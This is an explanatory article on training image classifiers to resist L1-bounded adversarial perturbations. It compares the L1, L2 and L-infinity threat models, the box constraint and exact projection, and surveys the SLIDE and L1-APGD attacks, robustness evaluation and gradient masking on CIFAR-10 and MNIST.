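# Training image classifiers to withstand L1-bounded attacks, and why it is harder than for L2 and L-infinity

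## What is an L1-bounded attack, and how is a classifier trained to resist it?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The network receives an image as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers, computed to make the network misclassify an image that a person would still recognise. An attack is a procedure for finding such changes. Every attack needs a limit on the change, since an attacker who could change anything could swap in a different picture. Attacks differ in how they measure that limit. In an L1-bounded attack, the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers must not exceed a set amount.

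The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007. On the scale used by GoogLeNet, the photograph classifier they tested, this is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and it is far too small to see. GoogLeNet classified the altered panda as a gibbon with high confidence, as OpenAI notes in its account of the example.

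Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by adding up many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If each input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum increases by ε·m·n. Even a thumbnail has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

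The panda attack spread its change over the whole picture. An attacker could instead change only a few pixel values, each by a large amount. Which of these changes is smaller depends on how we measure their size.

### Four ways to measure a change

Take a toy image of four values, and a change δ = (0.6, 0, −0.2, 0.3).

| Measure | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute changes | 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
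| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.36 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 0.7 |
| L-infinity norm | largest single change | 0.6 |
| L0 count | number of values changed | 3 |

The L0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same instead of doubling it. It is also ambiguous for colour images. Some researchers count pixels and others count pixel values, so changing all three colour values of one pixel can count as one change or three. The table counts pixel values.

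The radius, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that a given test allows. Under any norm, every altered value must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image, a requirement called the box constraint.

An L1-bounded attack can change any number of values in an image, although researchers often call such attacks sparse, meaning that they change few values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, describe the changes as very sparse and argue that they are worth studying because a classifier's decision should stay the same if most of the image does. Gradient-based L1 attacks do tend to produce sparse changes, because a limited total change does the most damage where the network is most sensitive. CIFAR-10, the benchmark used in most of this work, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, and a common L1 radius is 12. Within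 that radius, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, twenty-four values by a half each, or all 3,072 values by 1/256 each, which is slightly less than one step of an 8-bit file. All of these changes have an L1 norm of exactly 12, but a limit on the L0 count would enforce sparsity. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* by Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) covers the separate problem of defending against attacks on a fixed number of pixels.

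Researchers have studied L1 attacks less than L2 and L-infinity attacks. *EAD* (2017) introduced an early L1 attack and presented L1-based adversarial images as a complement to L2 and L-infinity ones, partly because the L1-based images more often fooled networks other than the one used to make them.

### Training as a minimum of a maximum

Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has just altered, with the attack running afresh against the network in its current state. According to Croce and Hein, most proposed defences that do without some form of it have turned out not to be robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual formulation. For the L1 case, with the box constraint written in, it reads

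$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right], \qquad S(x)=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\ \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with d values, and y is its correct label. The loss L is small when the network gives most of the probability to the correct class and large when it gives most to a wrong one. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change δ that produces the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. The L2 and L-infinity versions differ only in the norm used to define S(x).

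If a trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for a network of realistic size. Trainers therefore approximate the maximum with an attack, which finds a change with a high loss, though perhaps not the highest. If the attack keeps missing the same kind of change, training can lower the loss on the images the attack does find and leave the network vulnerable to the ones it misses.

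Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the substitution is safe. They took five images each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked each image from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different points, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But they ran these experiments with L-infinity attacks, so the results are not direct evidence about L1.

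The outer problem also looks difficult, because the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions one can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and update the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth and the attack only approximates the worst change. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

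### Projected gradient descent and its one-step relative

They used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. The name comes from minimisation, but here the procedure increases the loss. For one training image, it works as follows.

1. Add a random change within the radius.
2. Run the image forward through the network to get the loss, then run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Ordinary training holds the image fixed and asks how the loss depends on the weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and asks how it depends on the image.
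3. Move the image a short way in a direction that raises the loss. In the L-infinity version each value goes up by a step size α if its gradient is positive, and down by α if it is negative.
4. Project: if the result breaks the limits, replace it with the nearest point that obeys them. For L-infinity this only requires clipping each value's total change to between −ε and ε, and the value itself to between 0 and 1.
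5. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps is used up.

The trainer then updates the weights once, on the final image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Without the projection, seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14/255, which exceeds the radius.

Steps 3 and 4 have to change for L1. An L1 bound limits the total change to the image, so shifting every value by the same amount uses that budget poorly, and clipping each value separately cannot enforce the limit. Croce and Hein therefore write PGD in a general form, with one function that picks the direction and another that projects, and both need care in the L1 case.

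The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, takes a single step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst L-infinity change. For a deep network, it extrapolates linearly from one gradient, so its result can be far from the worst change when the loss curves inside the radius. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible attack.

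Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on an equal mix of FGSM images and unaltered ones. On MNIST, this reduced the network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same attack as the training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at larger radii and attacked them with PGD, they found no robustness. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later made the method work for L-infinity by starting the single step from a random point. They gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the sudden loss of robustness that can still make this training fail.

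### Why the number of steps sets the cost

One-step training is worth fixing mainly because PGD takes so much compute. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. Each attack step adds another such pair, so training with a T-step attack takes T + 1 pairs per batch, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). FGSM therefore takes two pairs, seven-step PGD takes eight, and ten-step PGD takes eleven.

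A more precise count is slightly lower, because the passes do not all take the same amount of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses the forward pass as its unit. A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights takes about two units, but the attack needs gradients only for the image, which take about one. Each attack step has one forward and one backward pass, so ten steps take about 20 units. The weight update, which in that work used a more elaborate loss than usual, brings the total to about 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary update. Training therefore takes roughly nine times as much compute, most of it for the attack.

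The original seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics card, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). General speed-ups have since greatly reduced training times, but multi-step training still takes longer than one-step training. With the same accelerations applied to both, Wong and colleagues needed 69 minutes for seven-step PGD and 12 minutes for their one-step method. The L1 case looks similar. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.58 hours for multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 hours for a one-step method with a random start.

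### Accuracy, radii and the word "harder"

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. The attack must be stated because a better one gives a lower figure for the same network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

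The radius matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, the network that Croce and Hein trained against L1 attacks has a robust accuracy of 60.3% at radius 12 and 70.6% at radius 8. Croce and Hein give the usual radii for this dataset as 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, but not every paper uses them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1 and 4/255 for L-infinity.

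The three usual radii do not represent equal amounts of harm either. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but has an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 uses a twelfth of the L1 budget but is about thirty-two times the L-infinity limit. Comparing Croce and Hein's 60.3% with Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% therefore cannot show that L1 attacks are easier to resist. The networks and attacks also differ, but the radii would not be comparable even if those were matched.

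"Harder" has at least three meanings in the literature. Jiang and colleagues call L1 robustness more challenging than L2 or L-infinity robustness because the training is less stable and more prone to catastrophic overfitting. In their experiments at L1 radius 12, multi-step training reached a robust accuracy of 55.8%, while the one-step method with a random start, which needs less computation, reached 36.3%. In the L-infinity experiments of Wong and colleagues, the corresponding drop was from 50.7% to 46.1%.

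Unstable training is a flaw in the training method, so a better method may fix it. A separate claim is that even the best training achieves less robust accuracy under L1 than under L2 or L-infinity, or loses more clean accuracy in making the network robust. Testing that claim requires a defensible way to match radii across norms.

"Harder" can also mean harder to guarantee. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of test images with a proof that no permitted change can alter their classification is a lower bound, which no future attack can undercut. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports L1 lower bounds of 97.11% on MNIST at radius 2.8 and 45.66% on CIFAR-10 at radius 5.54. The CIFAR-10 radius is less than half the usual 12, and the network's clean accuracy was only around 50%.

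## How do the changes allowed by L1 differ from those allowed by L2 and L-infinity?

In every round of projected gradient descent, the attacker moves the image in a direction that raises the loss, and the best direction depends on how the attack measures size. Close to a given image x, the loss is nearly linear in the change δ:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta .$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and g·δ is the sum of each gradient entry times the change to the corresponding pixel value. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the raw gradient at an unaltered image is typically too small to make efficient progress, so attackers rarely use it as their step. They instead use the steepest step, the change of a fixed size that makes g·δ as large as possible.

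### The steepest step under each norm

Under L-infinity, each value can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker should therefore move every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the FGSM step, δ = ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

L2 limits the sum of the squared changes to all the values, so doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to that sum. An attacker therefore does better by spreading the change across the values in proportion to the gradient g, which gives δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂.

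An L1 budget is also shared among the values, but each unit of change to a value uses the same amount of the budget, however much the attacker has already changed that value. A unit of change to value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker does best to use the whole budget on the value with the largest absolute gradient.

The steps below use an example gradient of (4, 3, −2, 1) and a radius of 1 in each norm, ignoring the box constraint for now.

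| Norm | Steepest step | Toy example | Gain g·δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε·sign(g) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | ε‖g‖₁ = 10 |
| L2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | (0.73, 0.55, −0.37, 0.18) | ε‖g‖₂ = 5.48 |
| L1 | ε·sign(gⱼ) on the value j with the largest gradient, 0 elsewhere | (1, 0, 0, 0) | ε‖g‖∞ = 4 |

In each row, the gain is the radius times a norm of the gradient, and that norm is the dual of the one that limits the attack. The L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. In general, the Lp norm, which takes the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers, is dual to the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

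The three steps also belong to one family. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses Hölder's inequality to show that the steepest step under an Lp norm changes value i in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, write an equivalent rule for p of 2 and above, and use it to move gradually between L2 and L-infinity attacks. At p = 2 the power is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As p grows, the power falls towards 0, so the sizes of the gradient entries matter less and eventually only their signs count. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, and the value with the largest gradient entry takes nearly all of the change. At p = 1.1 the power is 10, and the first value in the toy example already takes about 95% of the total change.

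Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, counted the values changed in CIFAR-10 images. A single L1 step changed exactly one value per image, while the L-infinity sign step changed an average of 3,071.9 of the 3,072. Both attacks had a radius of 64/255, but the same radius allows much less total change under L1. The L1 attacker could change one value by a quarter of its range, while the sign step's changes added up to about 771 times that range. The accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 94.4% to 92.9% under the L1 step and to 20.9% under the sign step.

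The L1 and L-infinity steps are nearly perpendicular for any gradient with no zero entries. The cosine of the angle between them is 1/√d for an image with d values, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.018, or an angle of about 89 degrees. The L2 step lies between them, at a position that depends on how concentrated the gradient is. Mehouachi and Jabari give the cosine of the angle between the L2 and L-infinity steps as ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖₂√d), which is 1 when all the entries have equal size and falls to 1/√d when a single entry dominates.

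A small change in the gradient can also change the L1 step sharply. If the first two entries of the toy gradient change from (4, 3.9) to (3.9, 4), the entire budget moves from the first value to the second. The L2 step barely changes, and the L-infinity step does not change at all. Jiang and colleagues link the instability of L1 training to attacks that change only the values with the largest gradients.

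### What the gains mean for a linear model

For a linear model, the approximation is exact and g is the vector of weights (up to sign), so the gain is the full amount by which an attacker can shift the model's score. Suppose the model has n weights, all of magnitude m. An L-infinity attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda example. An L2 attacker can shift it by ε·m·√n, and an L1 attacker by only ε·m, however many inputs the model has. L1 attacks therefore depend on the network being very sensitive to a few values, rather than on thousands of tiny changes adding up, which is the usual explanation for adversarial images.

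With 3,072 weights of equal size m and the usual CIFAR-10 radii (12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity), the shifts are about 12m for L1, 28m for L2 and 96m for L-infinity. If the model instead puts all its weight, M, on a single value, the L-infinity shift is about 0.03M and the L2 shift is 0.5M. The L1 shift would be 12M, but the box constraint stops any pixel value from moving by more than 1, which caps the shift at M. That is still twice the L2 shift and about 32 times the L-infinity shift. The ranking of the three attacks has reversed, so at these radii a model is most exposed to L-infinity attacks when it spreads its weight widely and to L1 attacks when it relies on a few values.

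### None of the three sets contains another

For any change δ to an image with d values, the norms obey a chain of inequalities:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The first two inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the last two when every value changes by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the L1 norm of a change can be anywhere from 1 to about 55 times its L2 norm.

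Changes with the same L1 length of 12 can have very different L2 lengths. Moving twelve values from one extreme to the other gives an L2 length of √12, or about 3.46. Moving all 3,072 values by 1/256 each gives about 0.22, a sixteenth of that. The largest possible L2 length is √12, because no value inside the box can change by more than 1, so each squared change is at most the size of the change itself, and the squares sum to at most 12.

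The table sets several changes against the usual radii, assuming that the image leaves room for them.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values from one extreme to the other | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L1 only |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L1 and L2 |
| Every value by 1/256 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 | all three |
| Every value by 0.009 | 27.6 | 0.50 | 0.009 | L2 and L-infinity |
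| One value by 0.3, all others by 0.0072 | 22.4 | 0.50 | 0.3 | L2 only |
| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L-infinity only |

Each norm permits at least one change that both of the others forbid, so none of the three sets of permitted changes contains another, and we cannot rank the three problems by difficulty from the sets alone. If the L1 set contained the L-infinity set, every successful L-infinity attack would also be a permitted L1 attack, and no network could have a higher true robust accuracy under L1 than under L-infinity. To cover every permitted L1 change, the L2 radius would have to be 3.46, about seven times the usual one, and the L-infinity radius would have to be 1, which permits any image.

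The usual L1 and L-infinity radii are chosen so that neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, note that this requires an L1 radius between ε∞ and d·ε∞, or between 0.03 and 96.38 for ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Below this range the L-infinity set would contain the L1 set, and above it the L1 set would contain the L-infinity set. An L1 radius of 12 is well inside the range. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 radius of 7.8 is also well inside the range for their L-infinity radius of 4/255.

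Croce and Hein then ask how much L2 robustness follows from resisting both L1 and L-infinity attacks at these radii. The obvious guarantee covers only changes with an L2 length up to about 0.22, less than half the usual radius of 0.5. This is because an attacker can escape both sets at about that length by changing one value by slightly more than 8/255 and spreading just enough change over the others to push the total absolute change past 12.

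For a linear classifier the guarantee is much better. A linear score cannot change more under a weighted average of two perturbations than under the worse of the two. A linear classifier that resists both sets therefore also resists every weighted average of their members, a larger region called the convex hull. A theorem from *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) gives the L2 radius that fits inside this region as

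$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}},$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For CIFAR-10 this works out at about 0.614 (Croce and Hein print 0.6178), which comfortably covers 0.5. It is also very close to √(ε₁·ε∞), the geometric mean of the two radii.

Real networks are not linear, so for them the result is a conjecture with some experimental support. Croce and Hein briefly trained one network against L1 and L-infinity attacks at several pairs of radii, from 6 (L1) and 16/255 (L-infinity) to 24 and 4/255, chosen to keep the geometric mean constant. Under the weaker guarantee, the L2 radius would range from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, but the measured L2 robustness was similar for all of them, as the convex-hull result predicts. This suggests that the L2 attack is in some sense intermediate between the L1 and L-infinity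 attacks.

### How the box constraint changes the L1 step

The steepest L1 step derived above cannot be applied to an actual image. At radius 12, it would change one pixel value by 12, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein include this range limit from the start and look for the change δ that maximises g·δ subject to both ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The solution depends on each value's room, which is how far it can move before it reaches 0 or 1. If the value's gradient is positive, the attacker wants to raise it, so the room is 1 − xᵢ. If the gradient is negative, the attacker wants to lower it, so the room is xᵢ. The attacker then takes these steps.

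1. Sort the values by the absolute size of their gradients, largest first.
2. Move the first value all the way to its limit, then the second, and so on down the list.
3. When the remaining budget no longer covers a full move, spend what is left on the next value and stop.

No plan does better than this one. If a plan used budget on a value with a smaller gradient while a value with a larger gradient still had room to change, moving some of that budget to the larger-gradient value would raise the gain without increasing the total budget.

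Take four pixel values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), the gradient (4, 3, −2, 1) again, and a budget of 1.2.

| Value | Gradient | Room | Boxed step | Gain | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boxed step gains 4.1. An attacker who ignored the box would put all 1.2 on the first value, expecting a gain of 4.8. That would raise the value to 1.4, but clipping would bring it back to 1, reducing the gain to 3.2 and leaving a third of the budget unused. In the boxed step, the second value has a larger gradient than the third but contributes half as much, because it is already close to its maximum.

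Kang, Sun and colleagues had already used the same boxed step in a Frank-Wolfe L1 attack in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). Their attack finds the best permitted point for the linear approximation, then moves the current image part of the way towards it. A weighted average of two permitted images is also permitted, so the method needs no projection. Kang and colleagues chose it because projecting onto the part of the L1 ball inside the box looked complicated. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that the exact projection is practical to compute.

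Croce and Hein calculated how many values the boxed step changes, on average, in random images whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At radius 12 the expected number is about 24.7. They also drew 100,000 random images and gradients to see how the number varies. A random value can move by one half on average before it reaches 0 or 1, so it takes about 24 values to use up a budget of 12, plus a fraction because the last value usually has room to spare. The size of the image hardly matters, provided that it has many more values than the step needs.

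The count will vary for photographs, which are not random images. In an entirely mid-grey image, every value has a room of exactly one half, so the step changes 24 values. In an image of pure black and white, every value has a room of either 0 or 1, and the step changes 12, the fewest possible at this radius. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, the step probably changes a couple of dozen of the 3,072 values, though it could change more if many values are close to their limits.

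The boxed step is therefore still sparse, but much less so than a step on a single value. Tramèr and Boneh had already found the single-value step inefficient because each iteration updates only one entry, so they updated many values at once as a practical fix. Croce and Hein's derivation partly justifies that choice. The box also changes what makes a network vulnerable. The L1 gain depends on the single largest gradient entry when there is no box, but with the box, the gain at radius 12 is roughly twelve times the average of the two dozen or so largest entries, weighted by their room. Changing a cluster of fairly sensitive pixel values can therefore do more damage than changing one extremely sensitive value.

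The box, which limits each value to between 0 and 1, hardly complicates L-infinity attacks. Each value has its own allowance, so clipping one leaves no budget to reassign to the others. The attacker can therefore take the sign step, clip the result to the box, and still have the exact best step. With values spread evenly and a radius of 8/255, clipping affects only about 3% of the values and lowers the expected gain by about 1.6%.

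Under L2, an attacker can in principle restore the length that a step loses to clipping by scaling the gradient up slightly. But if the gradient is spread evenly, a step of length 0.5 moves each value by about 0.009, so clipping rarely matters. Clipping matters more when the gradient is concentrated in a few values, though even then no single value moves by more than 0.5.

Under L1, a step that ignores the limits on pixel values would change a single value by 12, but a value chosen at random can move only one half on average before it reaches its limit. Clipping the result to the allowed range would therefore discard about 96% of the budget.

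## How are strong L1 attacks found, and why did weak ones overstate robustness?

The boxed step is the best move when the loss is exactly linear. Real losses curve, so an attacker needs many steps, and it matters how many pixel values each step changes.

With the plain single-value step, an attack at radius 12 needs at least twelve steps to use up the budget, because no value can move by more than 1. On a typical image it needs about two dozen. Attacks used in training often have only ten steps. Croce and Hein argue that even the boxed step would make progress too slow.

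### SLIDE: a fixed share of the values at every step

Tramèr and Boneh dealt with the problem by changing a fixed share of the values, usually 1%, in each iteration. Their attack, SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent), repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the permitted range.
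3. Select the values with the largest absolute gradients. At the 1% setting, this means 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.
4. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the result back to the permitted radius.

Croce and Hein ran SLIDE at radius 12 with a total step size of 3.06, which moves each of the 31 values by about 0.1.

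Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with single-value PGD and with the Frank-Wolfe attack of Kang and colleagues, running each for up to 1,000 steps against undefended networks. With a suitable share of coordinates updated at each step, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than either. They suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack did badly because its steps shrink in proportion to 1/k at step k, so the first few largely determine where the attack ends up, which may be a poor local optimum. SLIDE was also about as strong as the slower EAD attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, both gave a robust accuracy of 66.6% at radius 7.8.

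### The projection error

SLIDE and the L1 attack of Maini and colleagues first projected onto the L1 ball, the set of all changes within the radius, ignoring the limits on pixel values. They then clipped every pixel value to between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein showed that this leaves part of the budget unused.

The toy image from the previous section has values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), and the attack's budget is 1.2. The first row below shows the changes that an attack step might propose.

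| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| After projecting onto the L1 ball | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| After clipping as well | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Exact projection | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |

Projecting onto the L1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, here 0.3, so that the total change fits the budget. The first two values still exceed 1, so clipping removes another 0.1 from each. The attack could have used that 0.2 to change the third value more, since it has room to move, but the projection has already shrunk that change.

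The exact projection applies both limits together. It caps each change at the room available, and shrinks the changes only as far as the budget then requires. In the example, the caps alone bring the total down to 1.3, so a shrinkage of 0.1 is enough. In general, if u is the proposed image, x the original, and γᵢ the room that value i has in its direction of travel, the shrinkage λ solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\bigl\{0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\bigr\} = \varepsilon ,$$

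unless the capped changes already fit the budget, in which case λ is 0. As λ grows, the left-hand side falls along straight segments. The slope changes only where some value drops below its cap or reaches zero, so each value contributes two such points. The algorithm sorts these 2d points and works through them until the total fits. Sorting takes most of the time, so the cost is O(d log d), which grows only slightly faster than the number of pixel values. The ordinary L1 projection has the same order of cost.

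Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and generally uses less when clipping takes effect. In simulations with random images, when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the two-stage result fell well inside the permitted set, leaving much of the budget unused, while the exact projection stayed on the set's surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, which is in this range. The highest losses probably lie on the surface, which the two-stage method made harder for SLIDE to reach. Switching to the exact projection improved SLIDE slightly and L1-APGD, Croce and Hein's own attack, considerably.

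Clipping weakens an attack far more when it is done only at the end. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at L1 radius 4, with the added limit that no value could change by more than 16/255. L1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% of the images when they ran it without this limit and clipped the finished image, but on 92.2% when they enforced the limit by exact projection at every step. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 91.9%. An attack that meets its limits at every step can shift the remaining L1 budget to other values.

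### No fixed share suits every network

Even with the exact projection, the attacker must choose how many values to change at each step. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE against twelve CIFAR-10 networks, trying five different shares of values to change. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of these networks at radius 12 after a single 100-step run. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| How the network was trained | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | L1-APGD |
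|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| Against all three norms (Maini and colleagues) | 63.6 | 58.5 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| Against L2 | 47.0 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 27.1 |
| Against L-infinity | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 8.0 |

The usual 1% was the best setting for eight of the twelve networks, 3% was best for three, and 0.1% for one. A poor choice can make a network look much more robust than it is. At the 10% setting, the network trained against L-infinity attacks appears to have a robust accuracy of 59.4%, almost as high as that of the network trained against L1, but at the 1% setting its robust accuracy is only 14.2%. Evaluators could try several settings on each network, but few people testing their own defence would put as much effort into attacking it as they put into building it.

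### How L1-APGD adapts

L1-APGD (automatic projected gradient descent) sets the number of values and the step size as it runs. A 100-step attack at radius 12 on a CIFAR-10 image proceeds as follows.

1. Begin with steps that change a fifth of the values, or about 614, by a total of 12.
2. After each step, apply the exact projection, and keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
3. Every four steps, count how many values differ between that best image and the original. Divide the count by 1.5, and change that many values in each of the next four steps.
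4. If this number has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, reset the step size to 12 and resume from the best image. Otherwise divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it go below 1.2.

The early steps search widely, and the later ones refine the result. A falling count suggests that the attack is still moving towards sparser changes, where large steps can reach places that the earlier, denser steps missed. Once the count is stable, the attack appears to be close to an optimum and to need smaller steps. Towards the end, the steps typically change about two dozen values, which is consistent with the theory of the boxed step, although the procedure doesn't force this.

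Croce and Hein also use a variant that begins outside the permitted radius. It spends the first 30% of its steps at three times the permitted radius, the next 30% at twice that radius, and the last 40% at the permitted radius, projecting the image inwards at each change. The highest losses probably occur at corners and edges of the permitted set, which an attack may take many steps to find. These points are inside the larger ball, where they are easier to approach.

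In tests on two networks, L1-APGD with 25 steps was stronger than either SLIDE or Maini and colleagues' attack with 100 steps. When every attack ran for 100 steps, the L1-APGD variant that starts at a larger radius outperformed every competing attack on eleven of the twelve networks. It took 27 seconds to attack 1,000 images, compared with about 25 for SLIDE.

### Gradient masking and the case for a black-box attack

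L1-APGD fell short on a network whose gradients are a poor guide to adversarial changes. This problem, called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, can make a gradient-based attack fail against a network that is easy to fool.

Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits against L-infinity attacks of radius 0.3. Under L1 attacks of radius 10, its accuracy was 66.9% with SLIDE but only 15.0% with the Pointwise Attack, which uses the network's predicted class and no gradients. The network's first layer had learned filters that respond only when a pixel value exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attack cannot raise them past the lower threshold, while an L1 attack can raise a few of them well past it. But the filters are inactive at 0 and their gradients are zero, so a gradient-based attack like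 SLIDE cannot use them to find which pixels to change.

The exception among the twelve CIFAR-10 networks was built by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng in 2020. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The network classifies 79.4% of unaltered images correctly and still managed 75.0% under ALMA, a gradient-based attack, which would make it look almost immune to L1 attacks. The black-box Square Attack, which uses the network's output scores but not its gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.2%.

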